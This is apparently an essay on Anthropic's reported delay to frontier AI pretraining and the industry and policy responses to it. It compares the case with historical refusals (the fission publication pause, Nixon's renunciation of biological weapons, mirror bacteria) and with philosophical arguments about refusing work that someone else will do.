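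Google had presumably started training these models well before Anthropic's November date, so they show that a competitor kept its own schedule, not that it filled a gap Anthropic left. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent leap to its AI's help in improving itself, the process Amodei wants the law to slow down.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) found no comparable wish to stop among Chinese developers. Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-5.3 only a month before the first essay, and Anthropic's delay does not prevent Zhipu or Moonshot from continuing. If Amodei's figures are right and Anthropic makes no other progress meanwhile, a Chinese developer six months behind would be four and a half months behind after the delay.

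### Who agreed and who slowed down

Amodei published the first essay at 10 a.m. on a Saturday, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed it. Musk had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, in remarks that ETV Bharat reported on 15 September. The table compares what the companies said with what they are known to have done.

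| Company | Response | Known conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | Stopped for 11 days after its own incident, then resumed |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis called the direction correct | Kept releasing Gemini 4 models |
| SpaceXAI | Musk wrote "Dario is right" | No training pause known |
| Meta | Zuckerberg doubted the need for a general slowdown | Delayed a model for reasons of its own |

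Altman explained two days later that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'". According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any RL run likely to make a model much more capable. Gathering the evidence for a safety case first could slow training. But OpenAI had already held back its largest run in August to collect such evidence, so Amodei's essay probably wasn't the reason it adopted the practice.

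Altman also said companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. A company that writes its own safety case avoids most of the legal risk of a joint pause, but it also decides for itself how good its evidence has to be.

Outside inspection is the clearest change that spread from one company to others. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated similar steps. The accord doesn't itself slow AI development, and no court can enforce it, but auditors could make a future slowdown easier to verify.

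OpenAI published its own statement on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. It proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before models pass each new capability threshold. It suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick and promised to publish its own perplexity progress. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI described its September pause as having "a real competitive cost" and complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing what standards other labs follow.

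Publishing these measurements would be a change in conduct, and it would help with any conditional commitment because each company could see roughly how far another had got. However, the statement contained no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement. It also seems unlikely to have been a response to Anthropic's essay, which appeared the same day. OpenAI might have known of the pretraining delay from Anthropic's stock-market filing in October, but nothing in the public record connects the delay to the statement.

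### The proposed speed limit

Amodei now wants a federal law to do what Anthropic can't do alone. It would require companies to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit to testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators, and wait before using a new model to improve the next. It would also block the training or release of any model that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed.

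TechTrenches contrasts this with a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. The bill would have let a court stop a model only at the Commerce Department's request. The department would have had to show that the model was likely, in the near future, to cause over $1 billion in losses or to kill or badly injure over 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. An Anthropic policy official said soon afterwards that the company would revise the part about state law. The November proposal is much stricter, but it has no published bill text and no named sponsor in Congress.

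Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further by pushing for a compulsory pause, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call for a slowdown. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that the White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley suspected the leading labs of trying to preserve their lead. The same objection applies to the November proposal. A company that has just raised $81 billion can pay for evaluators and wait 90 days more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. Amodei's rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small companies but not the ones most likely to compete with Anthropic.

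### Doubts about the delay

In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic can now say it has done so, but outsiders have to take its word for the dates. TechTrenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November schedule or will see training begin. Embedded evaluators could confirm both and check whether staff observe the 14-day wait, but none has yet published such a confirmation.

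The delay was also older than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale, filed on 26 October, disclosed that the company had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, so the decision came before METR published its findings. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. TechTrenches sees the essay as the same fact repackaged as leadership. But the prospectus also makes the delay more believable because, as the blog concedes, a false statement in one can bring legal penalties.

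Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, so it is hard to argue that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. That doesn't mean the delay caused the rise. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Investors could also have known about the delay for five weeks by then. In September, by contrast, a dip in world markets had followed the prospect of an industry-wide slowdown. Investors may have thought a six-week delay at one company was too short to matter.

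Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic objection, that Anthropic could set its example from second place without accelerating everyone else. He draws this conclusion from Amodei's own account. Amodei says Anthropic improves the industry through a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers and so push competitors to match them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the method still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic lost less influence from the six-week delay than Amodei's theory implies, and it could accept a longer one.

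### What depends on January and after

As of early December 2026, Anthropic has not reached the date it planned to resume. It may start pretraining in January or extend the delay. Customers would not have had the delayed model by December even without the delay, because a model normally needs months of further training and testing after pretraining starts. Therefore, no competitor's release so far could have replaced it.

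A fair test will have to compare the next generation of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic's arrives about six weeks later than its rivals expected, that would be some sign that the training delay set the company back, though ordinary technical problems could also explain it. It would be harder still to tell whether the extra time made the model safer, because stronger security may prevent a theft that nobody ever learns was planned.

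Rivals could have read about the delay on 26 October, so they have also had little time to respond. A developer that changed its training plans in November might not disclose this until it releases its next model or its own prospectus. Congress has had even less time to consider Amodei's proposal, and the balance of power in Washington is about to change. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of how fast its research is moving, which should at least give outsiders a second estimate to compare with METR's.

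## Refusals by scientists and states before AI

People argued that rivals would carry on regardless long before language models existed. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, tried to persuade laboratories in four countries to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and heard that others would publish anyway. In 1969 the Pentagon wanted to keep its germ weapons because the Soviet Union had them. Since 2024, biologists have urged one another never to build a kind of bacterium that nobody can make yet.

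### The fission papers

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as uranium's, when a neutron strikes it. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a power station or a bomb possible. In early 1939, physicists therefore wanted to know whether fission released neutrons, and how many.

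Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct his campaign for secrecy. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that he might cable later to propose withholding results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had already answered the same idea with "Nuts!" Fermi also wrote to Joliot that week and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French group assumed Szilard had dropped the plan, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

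The Columbia physicists found the same thing independently, just as German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to accept a majority vote, and the *Physical Review* agreed to hold back the Columbia papers. The French then received a fuller proposal in a telegram of 31 March. Everyone would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had found what first but wait to print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

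Joliot refused. His group replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from fission. Those neutrons emerge seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled to explain this, and Joliot replied that he would publish anyway. His colleagues later recalled other reasons. Joliot believed in open science. The group did not expect every laboratory to honour a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose funding for their work on nuclear power. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany, and thought a bomb was many years away.

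Columbia would withhold its papers only if everyone else did the same, so one refusal was enough to end its restraint. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had the final say there, decided that secrecy was hopeless and released the papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). A British physicist warned his government, scientists in Germany wrote to two ministries, and both countries began official research on uranium.

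The French had greatly overestimated how replaceable they were. They believed that physicists everywhere were trying to count the neutrons, but Weart found only one other group, at Columbia, doing a similar experiment, and it had offered to wait. More groups could certainly have joined in. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history, Szilard paid for his own experiments with borrowed money. But the work also took ingenuity and a strong source of radiation, and few people had thought of doing it.

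If Joliot had agreed to even a short silence, the estimate might have stayed out of print until the end of the war. War broke out a little over four months after the April paper, and scientists in France, Germany and Britain then stopped publishing on fission anyway. But fission and the release of neutrons were already public, and German physicists could have counted the neutrons themselves.

### How American physicists stopped publishing

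The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing. Szilard asked a government committee to arrange secrecy, but in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. By then Szilard had withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He next asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which meant that graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper that predicted the element later named plutonium and, without his realising it, described the easiest route to an atomic bomb.

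In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that route, also without seeing where it led, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, proposing that they send every paper on fission to a committee he chaired at the National Research Council. The committee would show sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates, so that their authors kept the credit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government participation.

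The German advance through France helped persuade people to accept Breit's plan. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed it six months earlier. But Breit's task was also easier than Szilard's had been. He didn't need any foreigner's consent, and a few editors could stop a paper even if its author objected, so the arrangement was close to a binding refusal within American physics.

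The secrecy seems to have hindered Germany's nuclear project. German scientists measured carbon's neutron absorption later in 1940, got it wrong, and switched to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Caution is warranted here, because the German project was small and would still have been far from a bomb even with a working reactor.

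The physicists refused to share information, not to build the weapon. Szilard had helped to start the American project and wanted to slow Germany's. But in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

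The silence mattered less than the story can suggest. Maslov (1941), in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, had urged the Soviet defence commissar to pursue military uses a year earlier, citing research papers mostly published abroad. Flyorov had called for the stalled programme to resume at a seminar in Kazan, according to the Nuclear Museum. Soviet spies were also reporting on British and American work. So Soviet physicists had already got the idea from published papers. Flyorov inferred from the silence that other countries were taking it seriously, but he learned nothing from it about graphite.

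### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. The army had five disease agents ready for use, including anthrax, and two toxins. It kept them loaded in refrigerated bomblets and spray tanks at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the programme had only just come to fruition after 25 years of work.

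The Pentagon had insisted that it needed biological weapons to match the Soviet Union's, Time's *Defense* reported that week. Nixon rejected the argument. He said publicly that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Privately, he told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. His advisers also worried that cheap weapons could give a poor country something like a nuclear arsenal. Because the United States already had nuclear weapons, it was better off if nobody developed a cheap substitute.

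Politics also influenced the decision. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes it to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Thousands of sheep had died near an army nerve-gas testing ground in Utah in 1968, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism at home and abroad. Renouncing biological weapons let Nixon answer some of this criticism while giving up little, since he kept chemical weapons for retaliation.

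How much he gave up militarily depends on whether we judge the weapons by how well they worked or by how likely anyone was to use them. Tests had suggested that they could infect people over large areas. But victims take days to fall ill, the wind can change, and an epidemic can reach the attacker's own troops. Biological weapons have rarely been used, and Cross and Carus (2025) conclude from this that their military and strategic value is limited. They add that these weapons provoke unusual disgust.

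The November announcement left out toxins, poisons that living things produce but that can also be made in a laboratory. Keeping them would have meant keeping some of the same production plants, and would have given other countries reason to doubt the whole decision. Nixon renounced toxins too in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the biologist Matthew Meselson with changing Nixon's mind, though members of Congress had also objected to the omission.

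### The treaty and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A 1925 protocol had banned only their use. Nixon's decision helped bring about the convention. The United States would have found it hard to champion such a ban while it kept loaded bomblets in Arkansas, and his November statement endorsed the principles of a draft treaty that Britain had already proposed.

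But Britain had proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons before Nixon renounced them, and negotiations remained stuck for more than a year afterward because the Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. It dropped that demand in March 1971. The American renunciation was therefore probably necessary for a treaty by 1972, but not sufficient. The weapons' doubtful value also made agreement easier. There was no similar treaty on chemical weapons, which armies had used a great deal, until 1993.

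The convention had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders resisted intrusive inspections in every arms negotiation of that period, and they were unlikely to accept them in exchange for a stockpile that Nixon never expected to use. This weakens some critics' objection that the United States gave away its bargaining power by disarming first. Their objection resembles Karnofsky's argument that a company which has already stopped has less to offer its rivals.

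Around the time it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union began secretly expanding its own programme on a huge scale. Much of the programme operated through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the true cause in 1992, and Meselson led the team that traced where the victims had been when the wind carried the spores across the city.

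The renunciation therefore failed to restrain the United States' main rival. It is less clear that it made the Soviet programme worse. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and by the early 1970s some of its leading biologists were telling the government that genetic engineering would make them far more powerful. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and thought the Americans were hiding their programme better. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI may have encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports of secret American work. If he is right, the FBI was undermining the credibility of a refusal that another part of the US government was carrying out in good faith.

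The United States was still better off. The Soviet weapons gave Moscow no known advantage, since the threat of nuclear retaliation deterred their use whether or not the United States had biological weapons too. Almost every country has joined the treaty, and no government now openly claims a right to such weapons. Some have cheated, including South Africa in the 1980s, but they had to do it secretly and on a smaller scale than an open arms race would have allowed.

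### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each such molecule. In principle it would work as well as an ordinary bacterium, but the immune defences, viruses and predators that limit bacteria mostly recognise molecules by their shape, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium.

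Several teams had taken steps towards mirror cells by the early 2020s. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told the New York Times that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool" (Zimmer, 2024). In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build a mirror cell, and Chinese and European funders had supported related work. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to take the dangers of such cells seriously and raised them with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on catastrophic risks.

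In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. Most of the scientists had started out sceptical, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. They considered the obvious safeguards and found them inadequate. Mirror antibiotics, for example, might protect some patients but could not protect forests. A laboratory could make the bacterium dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but someone else could then remove the dependence fairly easily.

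The authors wanted funders to refuse any project that aimed to create mirror life. They also asked for a ban on making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and for monitoring of purchases of the chemicals involved. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue because it may lead to drugs that last longer in the body. This made refusal fairly easy, since a chemist could give up a distant goal and keep nearly all of their current work.

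The response to mirror life has been broad but mostly informal. At a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it to be safe. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have ruled out such projects and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. One of those funders, Renaissance Philanthropy, published its reasons in November 2025. Britain's main public funder did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. By February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed a formal moratorium. International talks continued in Singapore in September, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

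Nobody is publicly known to be still trying to create mirror bacteria. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research with that aim had stopped, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no active group in July 2026. The same month, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) stated that some laboratories "have articulated the goal" of building a mirror cell. This may refer to goals announced before the warning. None of these accounts would reveal a secret project.

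Scientists also disagree about how real the danger is. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune systems is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, wants laboratories to test for immune evasion with individual mirror molecules, which would not bring anyone closer to making a living cell. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that some scientists doubt anyone could make a mirror organism soon. Their doubts make the refusal easier to keep, but also mean that it has hardly been tested.

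That test will come if the work gets easier. Estimates put mirror life 10 to 30 years away and say it would need large investments. The UN's scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that falling costs could widen the range of people able to try. Researchers already disagree about the mirror ribosome, a machine for assembling mirror proteins. It would be a big step towards a mirror cell, but giving it up would deprive chemists of a tool they could use fairly soon to make some drugs easier to manufacture.

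### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from cases like these. In a 2022 essay making a case for slowing AI down, the researcher Katja Grace listed biological weapons among many technologies that people have held back despite supposedly irresistible incentives. She allowed in passing that such weapons might not be useful. Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that AI's economic and military value was so great, and enforcement so weak, that nobody could persuade authoritarian states to stop. The table compares the incentives and obstacles in each case.

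| Activity | Who could go ahead | Cost | Visibility | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fission neutrons, spring 1939 | Two groups at once, others within months | Small | Low before publication | Scientific credit and funding |
| Germ weapons, 1969 | The Soviet Union and several other states | Low for a large state | Low; plants can pass as vaccine factories | Small for a nuclear power |
| Mirror bacteria, 2026 | Nobody yet | Large, over a decade or more | High for academics, low for a secret project | Small; other methods can make the drugs |
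| Frontier AI, 2026 | A handful of American companies, with Chinese ones months behind | Billions of dollars | High for data centres, low for what they compute | Very large |

The biggest difference is the reward given up, and it favours Amodei's side. The United States gave up weapons it didn't expect to use, and biologists gave up a cell that nobody needed, but a frontier developer would be giving up its main product. Nixon could also rely on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union cheated, whereas a country that stopped developing AI might have nothing equivalent to deter a rival that continued.

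Supporters of restraint have the stronger argument about how easily frontier AI training can be detected. The Soviet Union could hide germ production inside a drug industry because both use much the same equipment. A frontier training run needs specialised chips from very few manufacturers and as much electricity as a city. An AI agreement could therefore start with physical evidence that the negotiators of 1972 did not have, although a data centre's purpose is hard to verify from outside.

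The two technologies also differ in where people could agree to stop. A mirror cell either reproduces or it doesn't, and biologists can stop well short of making one. AI models improve gradually while millions of people use them, so any stopping point is a numerical threshold that someone has to justify. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that with mirror life "we have the luxury of time", whereas policymakers were already trying to catch up on AI. AI may shorten that time. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from the day of the 2024 warning, estimated that mirror life was decades away, but the estimate excluded any acceleration of biology by AI.

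Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. Amodei, by contrast, wants democracies to slow AI development only as far as their lead allows. Both positions can be reasonable because the two technologies may differ in what a country gains by having them. A country's own mirror bacteria would not protect it from anyone else's, but Amodei thinks that careful developers can make powerful AI safe enough to be worth having first. Many people who want a halt to AI disagree, believing that whoever built superintelligence could not control it and would be as exposed as everyone else. Whether a government has a reason to keep building AI when a rival does therefore depends on which of these views it accepts.

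## Whether one should refuse when someone else will do the work

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate, has poor health and cannot find work. His wife's job supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on whether or not he joins it. The colleague wants George to take the post partly because it will otherwise go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the work along faster.

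If the colleague has the facts right, refusing seems to do no good. The laboratory makes the weapons anyway, and George's family loses an income. If George would work more slowly than the other man, refusing makes matters worse. Utilitarians, who judge acts only by their results, should tell him to accept.

Williams thought this was the wrong answer. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so what George should do with his own life depends on how zealous the other chemist is. His opposition to weapons counts as one preference among many, and a stranger's plans can outweigh it. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the convictions they have built their life around.

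Williams did not claim that George's refusal would reduce the number of weapons, or that integrity always comes before other people's lives. In a companion example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot 20 villagers. Their captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but he objected that utilitarians find the answer obvious and reach it without asking whether it matters who does the killing. He also didn't defend George by pointing to how bad George would feel. Those feelings express George's belief that the work is wrong, so George can't treat them as one more discomfort to weigh against a salary.

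### When "it makes no difference" is false

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, cared about results as utilitarians do, but thought people used the colleague's excuse much too easily. *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) discusses a scientist in George's position and the defence of British arms sales to South Africa on the grounds that another country would sell them instead. Glover pointed out that the same excuse would cover a contract killer or a concentration-camp guard, since somebody will always take those jobs.

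People who make this excuse sometimes mistake a small share of a problem for a small effect. A donation that saves one person from starving barely reduces world hunger, but it matters as much to that person as it would if nobody else were hungry.

Other versions treat effects too small to notice as zero. Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week they have moral qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed no one, yet all 100 villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the total harm, equal to the loss of one lunch, as he did the week before.

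Elections work differently, because an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. But people rarely know in advance whether their own act will tip the result. Kagan (2011) examined cases where many people together do harm although each seems to make no difference. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on his orders and one causes him to order 25 more chickens. A customer who doesn't know whether she is that one should expect to add one chicken on average. Likewise, one developer's refusal usually caused no delay but occasionally caused a delay of more than a year.

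None of this helps much with George's job, because a bandit who stays at home saves no lunches if another bandit is waiting to replace him.

For jobs like that, Glover looked at side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job may do useful research instead, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. Colleagues who respect him may think a little less of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and worked as slowly as he could without losing it, he would have to deceive his employers constantly, and Glover doubted that people can confine such a habit to one part of their lives. Refusals can also encourage more refusals, much as a small party that gains votes in one election looks more worth voting for in the next. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social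 pressures are less".

Glover admitted that these effects may be too small to matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, which very nearly describes George, has little influence on his profession and a lot to lose. If taking the job made nothing worse overall, Glover would not call it wrong.

People often answer the excuse that someone else will do the work by asking what would happen if everybody reasoned that way. Glover didn't think this helped. If "everybody" means every scientist whom an equally able one would replace, the answer is the same as for one scientist. If the question ignores what other people will do, acting on the answer can be disastrous, as when a country disarms alone in front of a hostile neighbour.

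Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover, describes a further problem. If people came to believe that they may do terrible things whenever somebody else would, they would use this excuse in many cases where it is false. A utilitarian might therefore accept the exception but want few people to know about it, which is awkward for a moral rule.

### What a group does together

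In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit therefore proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

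This works well for a laboratory where any one researcher could leave without stopping the work. The researchers make the weapons together, so none of them can use the others as an excuse. It works less well for George's choice, because he and the other chemist don't make weapons together. The other chemist has done nothing yet, and never will if George takes the job. A laboratory with enough applicants could even replace its whole staff, so the staff as a group could say that the work would continue without them. To reject that excuse, we would have to count everyone who would work there, including people who never do.

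Parfit also thought that replaceability should affect how people choose between good deeds. Suppose four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. One of the four could instead save ten other people elsewhere, and a fifth person would take her place on the platform. She should save the ten, because the miners will live either way. If she credited herself with saving a quarter of the miners, she would wrongly stay, because 25 is more than ten. Parfit therefore thought that substitutes matter a great deal to what people should do, but don't always excuse what they do.

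Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, looks at groups that produce a bad result that no member could have improved alone. Suppose George and the other chemist are the only two candidates, and each would take the job if the other refused. Each can correctly say that refusing would achieve nothing. Pinkert argues that people should also be willing to cooperate, so each chemist ought to be ready to refuse if the other would. George should then at least telephone the other man and offer a conditional commitment, as Szilard did with Joliot in 1939. If the other man says no, George's refusal would still achieve nothing.

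### How much difference one worker makes

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) applied this kind of reasoning to ordinary careers. A graduate called Sophie could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, the next candidate would save nine, so Sophie makes a difference of one life a week.

MacAskill applied the same subtraction to harmful work. An engineer who joins an oil company probably causes no more emissions than her replacement would have. He argued that the job is often the better choice if it pays much more than a harmless one and she gives the extra money to good charities. He was asking only what a person has the most altruistic reason to do, not what they are obliged to do, and he excluded jobs such as contract killing.

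MacAskill granted for the sake of argument that George has a reason to refuse, but thought most graduates were in a different position. Many have no deep commitment against the industries that pay best. Others oppose an industry because of the harm it does, and he thought they would be mistaken to refuse a job that would help them reduce that harm. His model of integrity was Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx.

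A post on an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog objects that people in finance can feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their money but only partly responsible for the harm they cause together with colleagues. It quotes a Wall Street veteran who thought that everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the damage. MacAskill could reply that a whole industry did this harm and that most of it would have happened without any particular banker, but he would then need to know how large that share is.

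MacAskill acknowledged that replacement can be more complicated than in Sophie's case but set the complications aside. Todd (2012) had already examined one of them in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* A replacement often leaves another job, which somebody else may leave their own job to fill, and so on. Suppose George would do 100 units of weapons research a year and his replacement 80, and that each would do the same amount in any laboratory. The table shows how much research George prevents by refusing.

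| Where the replacement comes from | Weapons research if George accepts | If he refuses | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside weapons research | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Another weapons laboratory, which leaves the post empty | 180 | 80 | 100 |
| Another weapons laboratory, which hires a newcomer who does 64 | 180 | 144 | 36 |

When the other laboratory can't fill its post, George's refusal prevents all of his own output, even though someone else took the job, because the field has one chemist fewer. In general, his refusal prevents the difference between his output and that of whoever enters the field at the end of the chain. This holds even for a zealous replacement like the one Williams described. If that man did 120 units and left a post at another weapons laboratory that nobody filled, George's refusal would cut the total from 220 to 120.

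The job the replacement leaves might also have been useful. If the replacement leaves a vaccine laboratory that can't find anyone else, George's refusal prevents 20 units of weapons research, but the world loses 80 units of vaccine research. If George then takes the vaccine job, he does 100 units there, so the world gets less weapons research and more vaccine research than if he had joined the weapons laboratory.

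Replacement is also less reliable than the colleague assumed. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill and Todd founded, once used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having presented the idea too simply. Employers often have no suitable second candidate at the same salary, and their first choice may be much better than the next. Even if half the harm in a very harmful job would have happened anyway, the remaining half is still a lot. The charity added that most moral theories that consider more than results would forbid shooting someone even if a hitman were about to do it.

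### Taking part in a wrong

Christopher Kutz, an American philosopher of law, offered an explanation of why that shooting would be wrong. In *Complicity* (2000), he argued that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, however little difference their part makes. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned without any single crew, yet each crew meant to help burn it. George would similarly intend to help the laboratory succeed, even though another chemist would have had the same intention in his place.

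This reasoning is harder to apply to someone who joins in order to obstruct. If George planned to slow the research down, he would do experiments like everyone else, but he would not be trying to make the project succeed.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin treated complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). On their account, the degree depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the accomplice acts, how much the accomplice contributes, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Being easy to replace can make a contribution less essential, but it doesn't change the other factors. The director of George's laboratory would be more complicit than its cleaner even if the government could replace the director just as quickly. George, who needs the money and dislikes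 the purpose, would be less complicit than an enthusiast who did the same experiments.

### Clean hands and victims

An obvious objection is that these philosophers should worry about the people the weapons might kill rather than the refuser's conscience. If George would slow the research, refusing could lead to more deaths. MacAskill suggested asking the people at risk what they would want. The villagers beg Jim to accept the captain's offer, and people living within range of the weapons would presumably want George to take the job because he would work more slowly.

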